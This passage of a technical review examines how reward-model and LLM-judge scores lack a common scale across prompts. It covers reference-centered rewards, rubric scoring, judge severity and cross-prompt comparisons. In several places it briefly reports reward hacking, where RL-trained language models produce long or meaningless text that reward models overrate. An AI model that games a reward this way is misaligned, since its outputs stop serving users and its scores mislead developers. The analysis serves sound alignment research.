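| Scores relative to the reference | Ordinary difference | Log-sigmoid difference | PAR difference |
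|---|---|---|---|
| −6 and −5 | 1 | 0.996 | 0.004 |
| −2 and −1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 5 and 6 | 1 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

A prompt offset left in the scores would distort how much the language model learns from each prompt. If a reward model added 5 to every cooking response, either transformation would almost stop the language model from learning about cooking. If it subtracted 40 from every response about contract law, PAR would stop the learning there too, while the log-sigmoid would strongly reward improvements to every such response, even those that were already good.

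For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as references. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses to each prompt and set the zero at the 85th percentile of those responses' scores. They then trained two models to predict the mean and standard deviation of a prompt's scores, from which they could estimate the percentile.

They tested the transformation on a small version of Google's PaLM 2 language model, using separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. They varied the penalty on drift to compare language models that had moved equally far from the starting point. The transformed rewards gave higher win rates at every distance, as judged by both a larger reward model and a version of PaLM 2. Models trained on them were also less likely to format answers as lists or tell users to see a professional, two habits that the reward models overvalued.

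The method needed both the reference and the log-sigmoid. Subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid made no difference, as the theory predicts. Applying the log-sigmoid to the original scores, without a reference, gave worse results than ordinary rewards. Fu and colleagues similarly found that PAR did much better with one reference per prompt than with none. One reference also did about as well as their default of ten, which requires 330,000 extra responses for 33,000 training prompts.

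These experiments show that the zero matters, but not that it has to differ between prompts. Both compare a reference for each prompt with the reward model's original zero, which may have been in the wrong place for all prompts. A better control would subtract one constant from every score, as OpenAI did for summarization, and then apply the same curve.

A common zero also helps when combining reward models. If two qualities are independent given the prompt and response, the sum of their log-sigmoid rewards is the log-probability that the response is good in both respects. For example, suppose one response beats the reference 90 percent of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another does so 45 percent of the time on one and 99 percent on the other. Their ordinary rewards have the same sum, but under the log-sigmoid rewards the balanced response is 1.8 times as likely to be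 good in both respects. In an ensemble, subtracting each member's score for the same reference would keep the offsets from determining the median and minimum.

### How much of the gain comes from the reference?

Fu and colleagues compared several ways of changing rewards by training a 2-billion-parameter language model with each. The table gives each trained model's win rate against the starting model, corrected for length, and its score on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that a language model grades out of 10.

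| Reward used in training | References | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | none | 50% | 4.6 |
| Original score | none | 0.1% | 1.9 |
| Divided by the standard deviation after subtracting the mean | none | 0.03% | 1.5 |
| Log-sigmoid | yes | 47.6% | 4.8 |
| Rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | none | 67.0% | 4.9 |
| PAR | yes | 70.8% | 5.1 |

PAR performed best, while training on the original scores failed badly, with the language model producing long or meaningless text that the reward model scored highly. But rescaling the rewards to run from 0 to 1 did nearly as well as PAR and needed no reference responses. This rescaling leaves every prompt offset in place and only makes the unit smaller, which has the same effect as a stronger penalty on drift. Fu and colleagues found that raising that penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 also reduced reward hacking. Much of PAR's advantage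 over the original scores therefore probably comes from its smaller unit.

The same problem makes the log-sigmoid's poor result hard to interpret. Fu and colleagues report a single drift penalty of 0.005 for these experiments, though each transformation changes the unit and so needs a different value. Wang and colleagues had adjusted the penalty to compare models at equal distances, which is fairer.

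PAR's benefits were also smaller with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that has no critic. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so it already removes the prompt offset and the unit. With Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate fell from 68 to 52 percent as training on the original rewards continued, but ended near 62 percent with PAR. With a Qwen model of 4 billion parameters, the original rewards did slightly better than PAR, with a win rate of 84 percent compared with 81.

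In principle, a PAR score is the predicted probability that a response beats the reference. Fu and colleagues found that these predictions roughly tracked the win rate reported by an outside judge, up to a prediction of about 0.8. Above that, higher predictions had little relation to actual quality. A reference-centered score of 3 corresponds to a predicted 95 percent chance of beating the reference, and this evidence suggests that developers shouldn't take such predictions literally.

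### A reward model that reads the reference

A reward model can read the response and the reference together instead of scoring them separately. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, built one called POLAR. They first trained it to recognize which responses came from the same language model. In each example, one model writes a reference and a second response, and a different model writes a third. POLAR learns to score the second response above the third.

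They then adapted it to human preferences by having people rank three responses to a prompt. The best one becomes the reference, and POLAR learns to score the second-best above the worst. The loss is

−log σ(r(x, ref, second) − r(x, ref, worst)).

Both scores share a prompt and a reference, so adding any constant C(x, ref) to them leaves the loss unchanged. Reading a reference doesn't anchor the scale. A developer could subtract POLAR's score for the reference compared with itself, which would cancel the constant, but the zero would still depend on how good the reference is. (The paper calls ordinary comparison-trained reward models "absolute", meaning only that they don't read a reference.)

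The reference does help the model judge the response, much as an answer key helps a teacher. On questions about science and technology, POLAR picked the better of two responses 81.0 percent of the time, compared with 54.8 percent for the best of the other reward models. In creative writing, the figures were 85.5 and 57.9 percent. The researchers tested the other models both with and without the reference in the prompt and reported the better result, though those models had not learned to use a reference.

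In further tests, the researchers separated the effect of the reference from that of the initial training. They used versions of a 7-billion-parameter reward model to train another language model, InternLM3-8B, and averaged that model's scores on 20 benchmarks.

| Reward model | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting language model) | 56.5 |
| Human rankings, no reference | 59.7 |
| Human rankings with a reference | 60.8 |
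| Initial training, human rankings and a reference | 63.2 |

The reference added about 1 point and the initial training added 2.4. Training the language model to imitate the same references gave 56.4, no better than the starting point. None of these tests compares scores across prompts, so they don't support using POLAR's scores for filtering.

### An option to reject everything

References tie the zero to whatever response happens to be available. Annotators could instead say directly when nothing they see is good enough. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) builds a reward model from choices that include rejecting every response. It treats rejection as one more option, with a reward fixed at zero. With two responses, the standard model for such choices gives

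P(reject both) = 1 / (1 + exp(r1) + exp(r2)).

This probability changes when both rewards rise by the same amount, unlike a preference between the two responses. If annotators on both prompts treat a quality of 2 as just acceptable, A's responses have rewards of 2 and 1, and B's have −1 and −2. Annotators would reject both of A's responses 9 percent of the time and both of B's 67 percent of the time. These rejections add information that can show B's responses are worse.

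However, annotators may not apply the same standard to every prompt, and the paper allows the threshold to vary. If they expect a quality of 3 on prompt A but settle for 0 on prompt B, they reject both responses 21 percent of the time on each prompt, and the fitted rewards are identical. Uneven expectations therefore cause the same problem as uneven references. This matters to a developer who wants the best responses overall, but not to one who wants to know whether a response is acceptable for its prompt.

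Some existing data contain such labels. Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference could mark a pair as "neither response is valid", which is evidence that both scores should be low. A comparison loss can't use this label because it needs a winner and a loser, but a model with an option to reject everything could.

### Comparing responses to different prompts

The most direct way to link two prompts is to ask annotators whether a response to one is better than a response to the other. The predicted preference is then σ(r(x1,y1) − r(x2,y2)), and the prompt offsets no longer cancel unless they are equal. Suppose annotators compare prompt A's worse response, of quality 3, with prompt B's better one, of quality 1. About 88 percent should choose A's. A reward model that centers each pair on zero predicts 27 percent, and one that swaps the two prompts' offsets predicts 2 percent. A few dozen such labels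 would expose either mistake. Once comparisons link all the prompts, the labels determine the prompts' relative positions, and only the global offset remains free.

Sun and colleagues argue that comparing responses to different prompts also produces more accurate labels. Annotators make fewer mistakes when two responses differ more in quality, and responses to different prompts differ more on average than responses to the same prompt. How much more depends on the share of the variation in quality that lies between prompts. The typical difference would be about 15 percent larger in HelpSteer, where about a quarter of the variation in ratings lies between prompts, but only 1 percent larger in HelpSteer2, where the share is about 2 percent.

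To test the idea, the researchers generated responses with six language models and labeled 40,000 pairs of responses, either to the same prompt or to different prompts. They then trained small reward models on numerical representations of the text and used each to choose the best of 500 responses to each new prompt. The reward models trained on comparisons across prompts chose better responses. Their advantage was large when the two responses to each training prompt were similar in quality, and it mostly disappeared when the researchers paired the best of ten responses with the worst. Randomly chosen pairs resembled the pairs of similar quality, so the advantage might be common in practice.

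Fewer labeling mistakes may not be the whole reason. Even a correct label on two similar responses to one prompt provides little information about what makes a response good, because they differ in few ways, whereas responses to different prompts usually differ in many.

The experiments also included classifiers that learn to predict whether a response won its comparison, without seeing its opponent. These generally did better than Bradley-Terry models, especially when many labels were wrong, but Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10 percent of labels were wrong. Comparisons across prompts should suit such classifiers, because winning then no longer depends only on how a response compares with others to the same prompt. When responses are compared only within prompts, the better responses to A and B each win 73 percent of the time. Against opponents drawn at random from the other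 three responses, the four win rates are as follows.

| | A, better | A, worse | B, better | B, worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Wins within its prompt | 73% | 27% | 73% | 27% |
| Wins against a random opponent | 89% | 70% | 30% | 11% |

A classifier trained on the last row would put all four responses in the right order.

But Sun and colleagues simulated all the annotators with existing reward models, whose scores they treated as the truth. A simulated annotator picks the higher-scoring of two responses with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the difference between their scores and β sets the annotator's skill. This makes comparing a poem with a program no harder than comparing two poems with the same difference in score. If the reward model providing the scores was trained only on comparisons within prompts, its offset for each prompt would be arbitrary, and the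 new reward models would have learned to copy these offsets. The tests couldn't have revealed this, because choosing the best of 500 responses to one prompt doesn't depend on the offset.

*Reviving The Classics* (2025) argues that people can make such judgments if their preferences follow a single scale of quality for all prompts. It points out that changing one word of a prompt without changing its meaning should hardly affect which responses are helpful, so responses to the two versions should be comparable. It also concedes that quality might change abruptly from one prompt to another, and comparisons would then carry over poorly.

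That argument is most persuasive for similar prompts. Annotators could probably say which of two cooking questions got the better answer, and a chain of such comparisons might connect cooking to contract law. But errors add up along the chain, and comparisons between distant subjects matter most to a filter that draws on many of them. Annotators need instructions about what "better" means in those comparisons. If they judge which response helps its user more, they might favor a mediocre answer to an important question. If they judge which comes closer to the best possible answer, they make the same allowance for difficulty that can distort ratings.

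The studies of image quality are mildly encouraging, because viewers compared different pictures and the results became more consistent with ratings. But a damaged photograph is much easier to judge than a legal argument. A small experiment could show whether the method works for text. One group would compare responses to different prompts, another would rate the same responses one at a time, and a third would repeat some of the comparisons. If the comparisons agree with each other no better than the ratings do, there is little reason to prefer them, because each comparison requires reading two prompts and two responses.

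If people turn out to be good at comparing responses to different prompts, a developer could avoid long chains of comparisons by choosing a few benchmark responses to familiar prompts and comparing every other response with them directly. A benchmark response would supply a common zero because its quality stays the same while the prompts change.

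## Do scores from language model judges and rubrics have a fixed scale?

People are slow to compare responses to different prompts, so many developers instead have a strong language model, the judge, grade responses one at a time. The judge scores each response on a scale described in its instructions, perhaps from 1 to 10, and the score becomes either a label for training a reward model or the reward itself. Each score is given without reference to a second response, but scores for two prompts are on a common scale only if the judge applies the same standard to both.

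### Twelve judges and the same essays

Judges whose scores correlate about equally well with human scores can still use a scale very differently. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national high school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them. Every judge's correlation with the human scores still fell between 0.47 and 0.56, which is possible because adding a constant to all of a judge's scores doesn't change the correlation. On four sets of English essays, the judges' averages differed by 15 to 33 percent of the scale, while those of two trained human raters differed by about 1 percent. The range is naturally wider for 11 judges than for two people, but the standard deviation among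 the judges was also 8 to 15 times as large as between the human raters.

Most of this is a global offset. On the Brazilian essays, the judges' average severity had a standard deviation of 64 points, while the part that changed from one essay question to the next had a standard deviation of 16. A developer who uses a single judge throughout can therefore rank responses without worrying much about its severity, though a fixed threshold would keep far more responses with one judge than with another. But all eight questions called for the same kind of essay, and a chatbot's prompts vary much more. The breakdown also can't measure a bias toward certain questions that all the judges share.

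When the judge changes partway through a project, the difference in severity becomes a prompt offset. Sunkavalli measured how average scores on the same essays shifted between versions.

| Change of judge | Shift in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

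Suppose a developer used Sonnet 4.5 to grade responses about cooking and then, after an upgrade, used Sonnet 4.6 to grade responses about contract law. A 133-point shift would lower only the legal responses' scores, by the equivalent of about half a point on HelpSteer2's scale of 0 to 4. Developers can't always keep using the old version. The provider cut off access to Sonnet 4 while Sunkavalli's study was still running.

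A developer can correct the offset by having each judge score the same set of human-scored responses and subtracting the judge's average error from its scores. With 100 essays, this reduced the false drop between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 from 133 points to almost zero on average, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points from the choice of essays. Individual scores improved much less, because the judges still disagreed with people about which essays were better. The typical error of the 12 judges fell from 191 points to 160, and to 154 when Sunkavalli fitted a straight line instead of a constant.

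The unit of the judges' scores can also differ from that of human scores. On two of the four English sets, judges gave weak essays relatively generous scores and strong essays relatively harsh ones, which compresses the scale. This pattern was absent on another set and reversed on the last, so no single correction would suit all four.

### GPT-4's ratings as training labels

In *UltraFeedback*, the best-known collection of machine-made ratings, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 grade about 256,000 responses to 64,000 prompts. GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave a reason for each score. The instructions described every level in words, and those descriptions, together with GPT-4's interpretation of them, set the zero and the unit of the scale.

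Cui and colleagues showed GPT-4 all four responses to a prompt at once, hoping to keep its scoring standards consistent. This probably helps it rank the four, but it could also lead a judge to score responses relative to each other, giving a 5 to the best of four poor ones.

UltraFeedback also contains an overall score for each response, which GPT-4 gave in a separate request that showed it only that response. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on these scores and another on the jointly graded scores, adding the same human preference data to both. The two models were about equally accurate on three of the four sets of human preferences used for testing. On the fourth, the model trained on jointly graded scores was right 65.2 percent of the time and the other 62.0 percent. Because these tests compare responses to the same prompt, they would not show any harm from scoring responses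 relative to one another.

A reward model trained on such labels keeps their anchor only if its loss uses the ratings themselves, not just the differences between them. ArmoRM fits a regression head to the ratings, so its attribute scores keep the anchor. Cui and colleagues' own reward model, UltraRM, loses it. They averaged the four ratings of each response and used the difference between two averages as the margin in a pairwise loss. Two responses averaging 5 and 4 then give the same training signal as two averaging 2 and 1, so the loss discards the information in GPT-4's labels about how responses to different prompts compare.

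### A critique, then a score

A generative reward model writes an assessment of a response before scoring it. DeepSeek-GRM (2025), from the AI lab DeepSeek, writes principles that suit the prompt, uses them to critique the response and then gives a score. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning to reproduce known preferences between responses.

If that training rewards only the correct order, it leaves the prompt offset nearly as free as the Bradley-Terry loss does, apart from the limits of the scale. The offset then depends on the wording of the instructions and whatever the language model had already learned about grading. The training would not correct a model that graded legal answers more generously than recipes.

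Wang and colleagues used a similar method to train a generative model on *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a collection of about 40,000 human comparisons. They also trained Bradley-Terry models on it. The table gives accuracy in percent for models trained on the whole collection. JudgeBench tests whether a model prefers correct answers to incorrect ones in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
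|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Generative, one critique | 82.7 | 75.1 |
| Generative, average of 32 critiques | 84.0 | 78.6 |

The comparison is confounded because the generative model started from a language model that already reasoned before answering. An attempt to train it from Llama 3.3 70B, the Bradley-Terry model's starting point, had failed. The best Bradley-Terry models, which learned from only part of the data, also came closer to the generative model, with 82.4 on RM-Bench and 73.7 on JudgeBench. Averaging 32 scores reduces random variation and breaks ties, but it can't remove a leniency toward one subject that all 32 critiques share.

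The human labels in this collection also lack a consistent unit. Annotators from Scale AI, who handled the English and coding tasks, mostly called one response "better" than the other. Annotators from Translated handled the other languages, and their preferences clustered near zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two companies trained their annotators differently, or that the prompts in other languages were easier. The Bradley-Terry models used the scaled loss, which weights each pair by the strength of the preference, so one company's labeling habits could affect how far apart the scores are in some languages.

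### The share of criteria met

A judge can also check a response against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), rubrics in reinforcement learning provide a reward for tasks with no checkable answer, and they add information about the quality of the reasoning when a check covers only the final answer.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the usual formula. If criterion j has weight w_j, and c_j is 1 when the response meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

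r(x,y) = (w_1c_1 + … + w_kc_k) / (w_1 + … + w_k).

Scores range from 0, when the response meets no criteria, to 1, when it meets all of them. Language models wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, working from a reference answer. The weights are 1 for an essential criterion, 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake, 0.7 for an important criterion and 0.3 for an optional one.

The paper states that dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable across prompts with different numbers of criteria. This division gives every prompt the same range, but a list of easy criteria still produces higher scores than a list of hard ones. Suppose prompt A's rubric has two essential criteria, one important and one optional, with a total weight of 3. The better response meets all but the optional criterion and scores 2.7/3, or 0.90. The worse response meets one essential criterion and the important one, and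 scores 1.7/3, or 0.57.

Prompt B's rubric has one criterion of each kind, with a total weight of 2. The better response meets the essential and important criteria and scores 0.85. The worse response meets only the important one and scores 0.35. The table also shows what happens if the rubric's writer adds two more essential criteria.

| Rubric for B | A, better | A, worse | B, better | B, worse |
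|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| With two criteria that both responses meet | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| With two criteria that neither response meets | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.18 |

With the original rubric, B's better response, of quality 1, outscores A's worse response, of quality 3. Adding two easy criteria, such as answering in English and staying on topic, makes both of B's responses outscore A's worse response. Only adding the two hard criteria produces the right order. The judge makes no mistakes in all three cases, and B's better response always scores higher than its worse one.

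In general, if the existing criteria have a total weight of W, adding a criterion of weight w that every response meets changes a score s to

(Ws + w)/(W + w).

This adds w/(W + w) to every score for the prompt and multiplies the gaps between scores by W/(W + w). The choice of criteria therefore sets both an offset and a unit for each prompt. Rubric scores give information about which requirements a response meets, but they are comparable across prompts only if the rubrics are equally demanding for every prompt.

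Using the same criteria for every prompt would avoid this. Gunjal and colleagues tried a fixed list of generic criteria, such as correctness and conciseness, but it produced worse language models than criteria specific to each prompt. They attribute the difference to requirements that the generic list missed.

Rubrics improved training compared with unguided grades. On 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark that grades with physicians' rubrics, a language model trained on a judge's direct ratings from 1 to 10 scored 23.9 percent. The score was 31.7 percent when the judge was also given a reference answer, and 35.9 percent when it was given a rubric. In the rubric version, however, the judge gave a single rating from 1 to 10 based on the whole rubric, so the scale still depended on the judge. The experiments also couldn't test whether rewards are comparable across prompts,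 because training used GRPO, which removes each prompt's offset and unit.

### Yes or no on a stated principle

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, reduce the rubric to one question at a time. Their reward model reads a prompt, a response and a principle, such as clarity, and predicts whether the response satisfies it. The reward is

log P(yes) − log P(no),

which is 0 when the two answers are equally likely and about 2.2 when "yes" has a 90 percent chance. The labels describe single responses, so for any one principle, training anchors the prompts relative to one another. The unit is log-odds.

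The researchers chose yes-or-no labels because people disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4. But people can also disagree about where "concise" begins, so strict and lenient annotators still have different thresholds. To produce the labels, a language model extracted principles and verdicts from written feedback on the HelpSteer3 responses. The researchers dropped "partially" verdicts and kept only principles that all of a response's annotators had mentioned in similar words. Before that last step, about 65 percent of the verdicts were "yes". A model that had learned only this proportion would score every response 0.6, so the zero depends somewhat on the mix of labels.

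This model scored 83.6 on RM-Bench and 76.3 on JudgeBench, compared with 78.5 and 68.9 for a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same prompts and responses. Part of its lead came from the researchers giving it the principle that best fitted each category of question. When they used accuracy of information as the principle for every category, its scores fell to 81.9 and 70.9. As with the generic rubric, using one principle for all prompts gives a common scale but makes the reward less sensitive to what matters for each prompt.

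A simpler version, which deserves more attention than the paper gives it, uses one fixed principle, helpfulness. The label is "yes" for responses that all three annotators found mostly or perfectly helpful, and "no" for those that all three found slightly helpful or not helpful. This version scored 79.9 and 71.4, slightly better than the Bradley-Terry model on both benchmarks. This suggests that one yes-or-no label per response can anchor a reward model without making it worse at ranking responses.

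### Wording, style and ties

If the instructions help set the scale, rewording them may change it. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items, each with two instructions that asked for the same thing in different words. On all four tasks, judges agreed with themselves less when the instruction was reworded than when the identical prompt was repeated. Agreement was lowest on the task that used an ordered scale. Within one family of models, larger judges weren't reliably more stable.

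Other recent studies also found that changing a judge's prompt can change its results. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) reports that small changes, such as deleting an instruction to give a score of 1.0 by default, can shift a judge's measured alignment by 1 to 5 percentage points, while changing the randomness of the judge's output shifted alignment by at most 0.6 points. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), switching to an equivalent prompt changed the majority verdict on several of ten questions. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the grading instructions, the order of the judges from lenient to harsh stayed much the same in Portuguese but changed considerably in English.

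Judges are fairly repeatable when the wording is held constant. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), judges agreed with themselves at least 95.5 percent of the time over five runs with the sampling temperature set to zero. *L2-Bench* (2026) had four judges check 76 yes-or-no criteria three times each. When the judges had a reference answer, between 0 and 5.3 percent of their verdicts were unstable. Even rare changes can matter in a short rubric. In B's original rubric, changing the verdict on the essential criterion moves the score by 0.5.

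Pointwise scores seem to be less affected by irrelevant features than pairwise verdicts are. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took pairs of chatbot responses and rewrote the one a judge had ranked lower to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, without changing its content. This reversed about 35 percent of pairwise verdicts, but only 9 percent of the preferences implied by separate scores from 1 to 7. In another test, the worse response broke one or more formatting instructions. Making it sound more assertive sharply lowered the accuracy of pairwise verdicts but hardly affected the scores.

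Coarse scores could explain part of this difference. Suppose an assertive tone is worth 0.3 points to a judge. That is enough to decide a comparison between two equally good responses, but it often won't change a whole-number score. In a test with responses of equal quality, where a tie was the right answer, 85 to 93 percent of pairs got identical scores, while pairwise judges declared a tie in only 2 to 7 percent. The four judges were open-weight models from 2024, so the exact rates may not apply to current models.

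Tied scores cause problems when the responses differ in quality. If 40 percent of a data set gets the top score, a filter that keeps 30 percent must discard a quarter of the top group at random. In GRPO, a prompt contributes nothing to training if all its sampled responses get the same score. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probability for each, gives finer values, but the small differences it reveals may come from style.

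### What a machine-made label costs

Grading with a language model costs far less than the 17 cents per judgment that Bansal and colleagues paid people. At the September 2025 prices listed in the RLBFF paper, a judge that reads 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) and writes 1,000 would cost about 0.01 cents per grade with the open model Qwen3-32B and 1.8 cents with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Grading each of HelpSteer2's 21,362 responses once would then cost about $2 with Qwen3-32B or $385 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with about $3,600 for human ratings at 17 cents each.

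Speed matters more when the judge supplies the reward, because reinforcement learning needs a score for every new response. Wang and colleagues report that their yes-or-no model takes less than 0.1 seconds per task, while generative reward models take more than 10 seconds. Developers can avoid that delay by having a generative model grade a data set once and training a faster reward model on those grades. A regression head would preserve whatever scale the grades have.

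Some of the savings should go toward human ratings that anchor the judge's scores. Three ratings for each of 100 responses would be enough to estimate one judge's average severity on one kind of task, and would cost about $51 at 17 cents per rating. If severity differs between subjects, such as cooking and contract law, each subject needs its own set of rated responses. Each new version of the judge also needs a new set, unless people's ratings of the old one still apply.
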